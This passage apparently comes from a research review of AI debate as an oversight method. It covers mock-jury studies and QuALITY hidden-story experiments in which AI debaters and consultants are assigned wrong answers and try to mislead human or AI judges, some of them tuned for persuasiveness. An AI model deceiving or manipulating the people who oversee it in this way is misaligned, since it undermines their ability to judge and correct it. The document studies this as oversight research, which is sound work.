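Asking people to predict an AI system's decisions is a more demanding test of whether they understand it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A line belonged to one class if a certain short stretch contained a peak and to the other if it contained a valley. Similar peaks and valleys occurred at random elsewhere on the line, so participants needed a coloured band to show which stretch the AI had used. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's decision after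 each guess, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback.

The researchers gave some participants a band in exactly the right place and others a band that was partly out of place. All the bands looked equally convincing. The table shows the results for the most accurate band and the two least accurate. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | Agreed they understood how the AI works | Named the right pattern |
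|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 people |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

In the last two groups, nobody predicted more than 75% of the decisions correctly and most people did little better than guessing, but well over a third still felt they understood the AI. An accurate explanation didn't guarantee understanding either, since only 23 of the 51 people with a perfectly placed band predicted at least 80% of the decisions.

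People's ratings matched their accuracy only when the band was in exactly the right place, and then only loosely, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements they rated. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. For the two worst bands, this may be because nearly everyone was guessing, which left few real differences in understanding for the ratings to match. That explanation is weaker for the group whose band was 85% right, because some of those participants predicted very well. The ratings may therefore have been least useful when the explanation was misleading, which is when a debate judge would most need to notice a lack of understanding.

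Some people predicted the AI's decisions well without naming the right pattern. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of decisions with the perfectly placed band, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the 11 who didn't name the right pattern may have learned it but been unable to put it into words, and others may have found a way to use the band without understanding the AI's rule. A transfer test for debate judges that asked only for answers could miss the same difference, so it would help to ask for an explanation as well.

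AI help could also lead people to overestimate their own ability. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that this illusion will grow as such help becomes easier to use. This is an argument from a review article, not an experimental result. The mistake would matter for people like the news readers in Rani and colleagues' study, who did worse once they had to work without the chatbot.

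### What an opponent changes

People seem to judge their understanding partly by how easy an explanation was to follow. A fluent lecturer leaves few pauses for noticing a missing step. An explanation that sounds complete, like the empty ones about Social Security, may discourage people from looking for missing steps. A confident tone suggests that nothing is in doubt. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that people are more easily misled when they believe a source is an authority.

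These experiments don't show how much each cue contributes, and a cue that ought to work may not. Earlier research had found that people prefer scientific explanations containing irrelevant jargon from another science, but *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to reproduce the effect in three preregistered experiments. The evidence that a demanding task lowers felt understanding is stronger, because researchers have found this effect with household devices, school physics and AI systems.

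A debate opponent can make an explanation look less complete. If a judge heard only the first road-salt debater, "spread enough and the ice will melt" might seem like a full explanation. The second debater's point about −21 °C shows that something was missing, and makes it harder to take the first debater's confidence as a sign of knowledge. D'Mello and Graesser's learners were also more confused when two speakers contradicted each other. But the opponent looks for gaps in the other debater's argument, and the judge's own understanding may have different gaps. Paul could hear every objection in the debate and still not notice that he doesn't know how brine is involved.

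The debate also remains easy to read, since both sides may be fluent. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both. Equal fluency helps to protect the verdict, because style then gives the judge no reason to prefer one side. But the judge may still feel better informed than they are, because two clear arguments may be as easy to follow as one. A smooth answer to an objection might even strengthen the feeling that someone has dealt with every difficulty. Rahman and colleagues' judges were still overconfident after a debate.

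Giving a verdict doesn't require the judge to produce much either, since the debaters supply both answers. Researchers could test whether this leads judges to overestimate their understanding by asking them to rate it, put the transcript away, explain step by step how salt melts ice, and then rate it again. They would also need a group that copied out part of the transcript instead of explaining, because Meyers and colleagues found that copying alone lowers people's ratings.

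## Mock jurors who hear opposing experts

Courts asked laypeople to choose between experts long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (2018), Hans and Saks point out that jurors need experts because they don't understand the subject, but have to decide which expert to believe when the experts disagree.

In 1993, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science out of trials. If some got through, it expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions from the judge to protect the jury. That expectation is much like Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Psychologists have since tested it on mock jurors, who read, hear or watch an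 invented trial and give a verdict. Because the researchers write the evidence, they know which expert's science is flawed.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

An opposing expert may make jurors more sensitive, meaning better able to tell good expert evidence from bad, or more sceptical, meaning less trusting of all experts.

Suppose a prosecution expert presents a study that is sound in half the trials and flawed in the other half. Some jurors also hear a defence expert criticise it. The conviction rates in this table are invented.

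| What the jurors heard | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution expert only | 70% | 70% |
| Both experts, if jurors become sceptical | 40% | 40% |
| Both experts, if jurors become sensitive | 70% | 40% |

A researcher who ran only the trials with the flawed study would see convictions fall from 70% to 40% in either case, and might conclude that the defence expert had taught the jurors to spot the flaw. Only the trials with the sound study can show whether that is true. If *C* is the conviction rate, the gain in sensitivity is

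$$(C_{\text{sound}}-C_{\text{flawed}})_{\text{both experts}}-(C_{\text{sound}}-C_{\text{flawed}})_{\text{one expert}}$$

This comes to 0 for the sceptical jurors and 30 percentage points for the sensitive ones.

*Battling to a Draw* (2025), from the American forensic science research centre CSAFE, describes mock trials with 1,716 participants in which a defence expert could cancel out the effect of the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. The researchers varied the rebuttal but not the quality of the fingerprint evidence, so it is unclear whether jurors learned when to doubt a fingerprint match or simply came to doubt fingerprint evidence in general.

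In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015), 335 participants watched one of two versions of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with strong evidence, the officer showing the witness photographs didn't know which was the suspect, and warned that the culprit might not be among them. In the version with weak evidence, the officer knew, gave no warning and asked leading questions. The judge then read either a short standard instruction or New Jersey's new one, which explains in detail how memory and police line-ups can go wrong.

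With the standard instruction, 26% of jurors convicted on the strong evidence and 23% on the weak. With the New Jersey instruction, 12% and 9% did. Convictions fell by more than half, but the gap stayed at three points, so jurors became no more sensitive to the strength of the evidence. Even so, their average agreement with "I understand the Judge's instructions" was above 5.5 out of 6 in all four groups.

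Expert testimony about eyewitness memory usually has the same effect. Wise, Sartori and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, cite a review of 12 studies from before 1995. The testimony made jurors more sceptical in ten of them. The reviewers could check eight for sensitivity and found it in only two. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions* mentions that jurors who heard an expert on false confessions likewise convicted less often, whether or not the police had lied to the suspect about the evidence.

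### One expert against another

The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert could teach jurors to recognise a flawed study. Austin (2013) reported in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments* that their two experiments were the only ones to have varied both the presence of an opposing expert and the quality of the first expert's research.

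In the 2008 experiment, members of the public read the transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. Depending on the version, a defence expert presented research that was valid, lacked a control group, or contained a confound, meaning another difference between the groups that could explain the result. In some versions, no other expert testified. In others, a prosecution expert also testified and either discussed the methods of that research or didn't.

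In Levett and Kovera's study, mock jurors convicted more often when a prosecution expert testified, however good the defence expert's research was and whether or not the prosecution expert had addressed it. Levett and Kovera had hoped that a prosecution expert who discussed the methods would make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research, but jurors became no better at identifying the missing control group or the confound.

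Their 2009 experiment used a sexual harassment lawsuit in which the plaintiff's expert presented a study either with or without a control group. Jurors again trusted this expert less after hearing an opposing expert. But those who heard the opposing expert discuss methods rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without, so they seem to have learned something, although their verdicts didn't reflect it. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports a similar discrepancy. Its participants rated strong expert evidence above weak evidence but didn't consistently apply the difference to their verdicts. Counting verdicts can therefore underestimate how much jurors learn as well as overestimate it.

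In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera explains that an opposing expert made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the research, and then doubt both experts. Someone who can't follow a scientific disagreement may reasonably take it as a sign that the science is unsettled. Austin describes a 2004 eyewitness experiment in which adding an opposing expert even lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

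A second expert can also undo what the first taught. Austin describes an earlier experiment by Cutler and Penrod in which one expert on eyewitness memory made jurors more sensitive to how well the witness had seen the crime. When another expert disputed the research, jurors became less sensitive to those conditions and more sceptical of the witness. But a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so this doesn't mean consultancy would teach a judge more than debate.

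*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three experiments, including one on ways to improve the opposing expert's testimony. Levett concluded that the improvements needed more research and that a traditional opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony. One of the experiments used a sexual harassment trial and may be the one published in 2009, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

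### Cross-examination

The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". It is the part of a trial most like a debate, because a lawyer can press an expert on a particular weakness.

Whether cross-examination helps jurors spot a flaw in a study depends on the flaw. Kovera reports that well-informed questions helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but not a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to measure, or an unreliable psychological test. In the control-group experiment, jurors who heard a lawyer question the study's methods rated the sound study above the flawed one, while those who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both highly. Austin suggests that a missing control group is easier to grasp than a confound. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective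 means to educate jurors* notes that, without instruction, people also don't realise that small samples are more likely to give wrong results.

Austin tested flaws that are harder to spot. Mock jurors watched a civil trial that included evidence from an intelligence test. Versions of the trial differed in how consistent the test's results were and whether the experimenter could have biased them. Questions that exposed these problems didn't help jurors evaluate the test, whether the questions came from a lawyer or a judge.

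Lawyers may not ask such questions. Austin also gave the case to 95 attorneys, who rated the unreliable test lower but didn't write questions to expose its unreliability. Two AI debaters with expert knowledge might be better at finding the flaw, but Austin's jurors didn't benefit even when someone pointed it out.

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) reports a more encouraging result from 192 students in 32 juries of six. The students listened to a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's colon cancer. Each side's expert had studied rats, with opposite results. One study was strong, with a control group, a realistic way of giving the rats PCBs, and peer review, while the other lacked all three. The researchers varied which side had the strong study, so jurors couldn't appear sensitive to the quality of the research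 just by favouring the worker or the company.

All the juries heard lawyers question both experts' credentials and pay. Half also heard questions about the flaws in the weak study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, then deliberated for up to half an hour and rated them again.

| Cross-examination | Strong expert before | Strong expert after | Weak expert before | Weak expert after |
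|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay only | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Flaws in the weak study too | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |

After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the strong expert 1.55 points above the weak one, compared with 0.40 points for the other jurors. They had gained trust in the strong expert and lost it in the weak one, as sensitive jurors should. Before deliberating, however, they had rated the two almost equally. They may have needed to discuss the flaws to see why they mattered, much as Chi's students learned more from a tutorial when they watched it with a partner.

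The results for verdicts are less convincing. Jurors also gave a verdict and a confidence rating, which the researchers combined into a 22-point scale running from certainty in the wrong verdict to certainty in the right one. In their statistical model, deliberation reliably improved verdicts only after questions about the flaws, but the raw averages rose by about 1.2 points in both conditions. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the strong study, and the rest chose the other verdict or couldn't agree in time.

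Of the jurors' comments about the experts, 80% concerned the substance of their testimony and 14% concerned credentials, pay or the like. Among juries that had heard about the flaws, jurors who favoured the right verdict were more persuasive when they commented more on credentials, pay and the like. The researchers had matched the experts on credentials and pay, so these comments couldn't show which study was better, and some jurors may have joined the right side for reasons as poor as Paul's.

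The design also has a gap, because the lawyers never challenged the strong study's methods. Jurors may have been reacting partly to which expert's research was attacked. Austin makes a similar criticism of an earlier experiment with 55 students, which the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) also describes. A dishonest debater would attack the strong study too, perhaps by objecting that its rats were the wrong breed, and the judge would then have to tell a sound objection from a baseless one.

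### Explanations that made jurors more sensitive

Jurors have done better when an expert showed them how to apply a general point to the evidence. Kovera describes a 2015 experiment in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain how each flaw in a study undermined its conclusion. This made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research, which spoken criticism alone had not done. In *Does expert psychological testimony inform or influence juror decision making* (Kovera, Gresham and colleagues, 1997), expert testimony about child sexual abuse made jurors more sensitive to behaviour associated with abuse when experts related their testimony to the facts of the case, while standard testimony made them less sensitive.

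The largest improvement came from a set of 24 slides about eyewitness evidence, which Pawlenko and colleagues tested on 293 students. Papailiou and colleagues report that about 30% of jurors given ordinary instructions convicted, whether the evidence was strong or weak. With the slides, 55% convicted on strong evidence and 16% on weak, so sensitivity rose by roughly 39 points. The slides taught jurors what to look for without arguing for either side. But in a debate, both sides could present slides, and one set would be misleading.

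### Applying the test to AI debate

Most AI debate experiments pass part of this test because one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. A judge who distrusts both equally can only guess, so scepticism alone can't raise accuracy above 50%. When judges do better than that, something in the debate must have helped them tell the sides apart, though it could have been an evasive reply rather than the quality of the evidence.

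Consultancy experiments need more care because a judge can score well without learning anything, simply by rejecting everything the consultant says. That judge would be right 100% of the time if the consultant always lied, but only half the time if the consultant were wrong half the time. Researchers can detect this strategy by reporting accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants.

Scepticism can also improve an overconfident judge's Brier score if hearing an opponent makes the judge less sure, even when the judge gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lower confidence could therefore explain part of the difference that Rahman and colleagues found between debate and consultancy. The lower confidence would still be useful, because an overseer should know when a verdict is doubtful.

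To find out whether judges respond to the evidence itself, researchers would have to vary its quality while keeping the right answer the same. The second debater in the road-salt debate could explain how brine freezes in one version and offer only a story about one icy road in another. The first debater could answer each with a sound objection or a baseless one. Ines should be surer of her verdict after the explanation than after the story, and a baseless objection shouldn't shake her much. Paul might be equally sure every time, as long as the first debater kept dodging questions.

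### How far the comparison goes

Mock trials are much shorter than real ones, and many leave out deliberation. Papailiou and colleagues' participants watched a video of about 35 minutes online and gave verdicts without deliberating. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, jurors rated the strong expert clearly above the weak one only after they had talked, so studies without deliberation may underestimate what a jury can learn. Most AI debate experiments also use judges who work alone, so mock trials without deliberation resemble those experiments more than they resemble a real court.

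A juror who trusts neither expert can acquit because the prosecution hasn't proved its case, but a debate judge has to favour one answer or say 50%. Some of the scepticism in mock trials may therefore come from jurors applying the burden of proof, which most debates don't have.

The experts in these trials also read from scripts, and nobody had trained them to win, but their manner still influenced jurors. In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, jurors treated an arrogant expert with good evidence much like a likeable expert with poor evidence. An AI debater trained on judges' verdicts would soon learn not to sound arrogant, and would learn which objections persuade judges, whether or not they are sound. The same training could teach an honest debater to use demonstrations like the one that helped jurors in 2015.

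## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Mock jurors hear all the evidence that researchers have written for the trial. But in the main debate experiments with human judges from 2022 to 2024, the debaters argued about a short story that they could read and the judge couldn't, or could only skim.

The stories come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers prefer its hard questions, which careful readers answer correctly but most people get wrong after skimming the text for 45 seconds. For a debate, they keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that a judge who hasn't read the story represents a non-expert and someone who has read it represents an expert. Fiction works well for this because judges can't already know the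 answer. In the experiment he and his colleagues ran in 2023, judges started 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

### Written arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version of this kind of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They paid 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations attached. A writer earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

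The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. They saw the story alone, the story with quotations for both answers, or the story with both quotations and arguments. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same for the other questions. Quotations helped people find the right part of the story, but adding arguments did not improve their accuracy.

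Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, often because they didn't trust them. These judges were no more or less accurate than the others. Judges slightly favoured longer arguments, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long.

The writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out flaws in the others' arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 32 judges for a trial run and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, with the story open. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain. After the rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. When they saw quotations without arguments,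 they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time.

The researchers then changed the pay so that judges could expect to gain from answering only if they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more and made fewer mistakes, but arguments still didn't help. They were right 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3% with arguments, compared with 66.7% and 13.7% without them. None of the differences between reading and not reading arguments was significant. Bad writing doesn't seem to be the reason, since the researchers gave the arguments average ratings above 7 out of 10 and found that most rebuttals addressed the opposing argument.

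One question was about an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was that the ship mainly wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer suggested that these masters were probably bounty hunters. The other writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that absence, but a judge with the text open can search it for "bounty hunters".

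Parrish and colleagues also noticed that some questions were about facts, while others called for interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story. Writers defending a wrong interpretation could make a reasonable case, and for some of these questions both answers were partly right. A debate can hardly help a judge find the right answer to a question if careful readers could disagree about it.

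### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues changed the procedure in 2023 by hiding the story completely, letting the judge ask questions, and letting the debate continue until the judge ended it. They suspected that the earlier judges had learned as much from skimming the story as from the arguments. They also thought that writers who never had to defend a claim had less reason to be honest.

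The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were members of New York University's debate team and six were researchers on the project. The table shows the judges' accuracy and the number of sessions, both when the debaters or consultants were people and when they were GPT-4.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

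The researchers estimated that careful readers would answer only about 92.5% of the questions correctly, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. Judges of debates between humans came fairly close to this accuracy without seeing the story.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than the ten-point gap suggests. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers introduced consultancy in June, four months after the first debates, and by then a somewhat different group of people was taking part. When they allowed for differences between judges, the *p*-value was 0.049.

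With GPT-4, debate was no better than consultancy. Debate helps most when a consultant arguing alone could deceive the judge, and GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, perhaps because they kept suspecting it of lying.

Judges were also better calibrated in human debates. The average gap between their final confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points, against 17 in human consultancies. They were still overconfident when nearly certain, and judges of human debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score based on

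$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who says 50% at once and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so the average judge would have done better to say 50% than to question a consultant. This is possible even with 74% accuracy because confident mistakes are so expensive. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 5% scores below −4.

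### AI debaters and the effect of persuasion

In February 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported the first clear success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words each per round. A consultant could write up to 300. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. They did not select judges for accuracy, because nobody would have an answer key in real oversight.

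In the main test, these 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People were still right 60% of the time without any help, probably because the wording of some answers revealed whether they were correct. This figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is only approximate. The comparison with consultancy is firmer because the same judges answered the same 47 questions. Debate also gave them better Brier scores than consultancy did.

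Unlike the judges in 2023, these judges were underconfident after debates. Judges of debates without questions gave about two thirds of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. An overseer could use a confidence cut-off like this to decide which questions need more work.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to win over a judge. They then ran a tournament between 20 debaters and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

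$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

In the main test, human judges saw a GPT-4-Turbo debater that chose each argument from 16 versions and had a rating of 141. It should therefore beat a Claude 2.1 debater rated 79 about 59% of the time, and a GPT-3.5 debater rated −60 about 76% of the time.

AI judges were more accurate when two equally matched debaters were both rated as highly persuasive. More persuasive debaters were better at defending either answer, but their advantage was larger when they defended the right one. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive, because persuasive consultants were especially good at defending wrong answers. According to Julian Michael, part of this decline may be due to the AI judge, which believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

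There is less evidence that persuasive debaters help human judges. In a further 519 judgments, people judged debates and consultancies by the weaker Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 models. They were less accurate in these debates than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, where debate accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But their accuracy was nearly the same with Claude as with GPT-3.5, despite the 139-point gap between the models' ratings. Those ratings came from AI judges, and people seem to find different things persuasive than AI judges do.

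These experiments also can't separate persuasiveness from general ability. Within each family of models, the more persuasive debaters used more real quotations from the story, so their persuasiveness partly reflects skill at finding evidence. Nobody had trained these models to win by any means available, so they may not have found the tricks that work best on people.

### Quotations the judge could trust

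A judge who can't read the story needs a way to check the debaters' claims about it. Otherwise, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Michael and colleagues let each debater highlight up to 250 characters of exact text per turn. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly. Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic had used a similar system in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, where even a harmless copying error made a quotation count as unverified.

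Khan and colleagues tested how much these quotations mattered to an AI judge. The judge was less accurate when it saw only the arguments, and most accurate when it saw only the quotations. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept them anyway because they considered this format more natural for people.

Human judges also relied on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they based their decisions mainly on quotations. In an earlier study by Parrish and colleagues, judges did slightly better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, although the difference in the two-turn experiment wasn't significant.

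Verified quotations can still mislead, because the software checks only whether the words are in the story. Both arguments accurately quoted the ship's remark about its masters. In a debate, the opponent can supply missing context, but a judge listening to one consultant has to ask for it.

### The judges' own questions

Michael and colleagues decided to let judges ask questions because of problems in a pilot where they couldn't. The judges were sometimes confused about something basic that neither debater addressed. The debaters kept repeating the same points, or stopped too early because the honest debater thought the case was already clear.

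Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round with debates in which the judge only read the finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate in both. This surprised the researchers, since questions should have let judges steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. The debaters may already have been presenting the best quotations they could find, leaving little for questions to bring out.

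In consultancy, judges depended more on their questions. The experienced judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment learned to ask for a longer version of a quotation, or for passages from a part of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. These requests sometimes exposed a lie, but a dishonest consultant could also reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

Neither team tested whether asking questions helped judges understand the story.

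### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams read the debates that judges got wrong and listed the causes, of which a mistake could have several. The percentages for Michael and colleagues are based on 24 debates, so 4% in their column is one debate.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge misread the debate or missed something clear | 38% | 25% |
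| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Right answer was only implied by the story | 4% | 14% |

Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment also ended a quarter of these debates after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other. Khan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of rounds. But they found that in 26% of the debates their judges got wrong, no short quotation could easily show why the right answer was right.

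In consultancy, the main problem was hidden evidence. Judges failed to get a key passage out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues studied and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues studied. When a consultant produced no contrary evidence, the judge couldn't tell whether any existed.

The researchers knew the right answers when they looked for the causes of judges' mistakes. A quotation can look decisive to someone who has read the whole story, so a judge who missed it may seem more careless than they were. Still, in both lists, a common cause of mistakes is that the honest debater hadn't shown the judge the right passage. Better debaters could solve this, but Michael and colleagues note that dishonest debaters would become more skilful too.

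When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgments from different judges on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They couldn't say whether this corrected for careless judges or for occasional bad performances by the honest debater.

### Seeing both sides without a rebuttal

The original argument for debate was that an opponent can refute a lie. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether refutation explained the results. They trained a small model to win debates about QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts, and its accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. The debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they had before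 training.

The researchers then compared debate with a procedure in which two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time after reading both consultants, and 77% of the time in debates, where each side could respond to the other. With only one consultant, accuracy was 68%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers. Debates with one round, which left no chance to reply, gave the same accuracy as debates with two.

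Either these debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge made little use of their refutations. The debaters were based on an eight-billion-parameter model, far weaker than current ones, so stronger debaters might gain more from the chance to reply. But the result fits the earlier finding that quotations helped an AI judge more than arguments did.

Researchers still use hidden stories. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), AI models judge debates about QuALITY texts that they can't see. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used detective stories that their human judges hadn't read. Each side opened with facts chosen from the story, and the researchers changed the style of later speeches but not these openings. They kept only altered debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict and moved no AI judge in the opposite direction, so a random choice of altered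 speeches might have shifted human verdicts less.

### Learning a fact about the story

The judge in a human debate saw only 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 of its 27,700 characters. Michael and colleagues consider this a good sign, because it suggests that debate could help with bodies of knowledge too large for anyone to read. Seeing so little also limited what the judge could have learned about the story.

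A judge who receives the decisive quotation has learned a fact. If the quotation settles the question by itself, the judge may also understand why the answer is right, unlike Paul in the road salt example. But the judge may know nothing about the rest of the story, and a fact about an imaginary spaceship has few uses outside the story. None of these experiments included a transfer test or questioned judges again later.

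Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues let each person judge only one question about a given story, because information from one debate might have helped with the next. This was sensible for measuring verdicts, but any such help would have been evidence that judges had learned something. QuALITY has about 20 questions for many of its stories, so researchers could easily ask judges a second question about the same story without a debate and compare their answers with those of people who had seen no debate.

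The second question would have to test whether the judge can apply what they learned to something new. Suppose a judge has learned only that the alien ship must deliver its passengers undamaged. An experimenter could ask how the passengers might force the ship to turn back. In the story, one of them threatens to kill everyone on board. A judge who understood the ship's purpose might work this out, while one who had only noticed that the other debater had no evidence for bounty hunters would probably have to guess.

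The judges may also have become better at judging, because Michael and colleagues told them the right answer after each debate and held regular meetings to discuss mistakes. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, who were also told the answer each time, became about four percentage points more accurate with practice. But they improved by a similar amount whether or not they saw arguments, so they may simply have become used to the task.

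### When the judge can see the evidence

When the judge can't read the story, the debaters provide access to evidence, point out the important parts, and explain what they mean. A judge who already has the whole text doesn't need the debaters for access, but they can still point to a useful passage and explain it. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, pointing to passages raised judges' accuracy by between four and ten percentage points, but adding explanations didn't improve it further.

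Debate also has less room to improve accuracy when the judge can read the text, because that judge will usually start with a better chance of being right than one who sees only two answers. A judge with the text can also check some claims alone, for example by searching for "bounty hunters". A judge without it has to reason that an opponent who could find any mention of bounty hunters would have quoted it.

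Being allowed to read the evidence may help a judge little if it is a million lines of software or a scientific literature that would take years to read. The judge still depends on somebody else to find the right passage, much like a judge who can't see the story. The hidden-text experiments are most relevant to such cases, provided that the important evidence fits into a few short quotations that the judge can understand.

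Often the judge can read everything and still not know what follows from it. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving asks, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In these experiments the debaters knew more about a story, but they could also be better at reasoning. Researchers have studied gaps in reasoning skill by giving the judge the whole problem, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, or by relying on the judge's lack of expertise, as Carro and colleagues did. Michael reports that Google DeepMind's tests on science and general-knowledge questions, with AI judges and no hidden text, did not show the benefit found in the story experiments.

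The road salt example is closer to this kind of question. A verified quotation from the engineers' manual could lead Ines to the right verdict, but it wouldn't prepare her for the question about the barrel.

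## Debates read by judges who already hold a view

Nearly all the judges in the hidden-story debates began undecided, because they had no opinions about subjects such as an invented alien ship. People do have opinions about face masks and climate change. A debate on those topics can talk a judge out of a wrong answer or a right one. Both Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues asked judges for their answers before and after a debate, so it is possible to count the changes in each direction.

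### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. They then heard either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a single GPT-4o consultant that argued for an assigned answer. The AI systems had source documents to cite. Each session had three rounds, during which the judge could ask questions, and took about 11 minutes. The judge then gave a final verdict, a confidence rating and written reasons.

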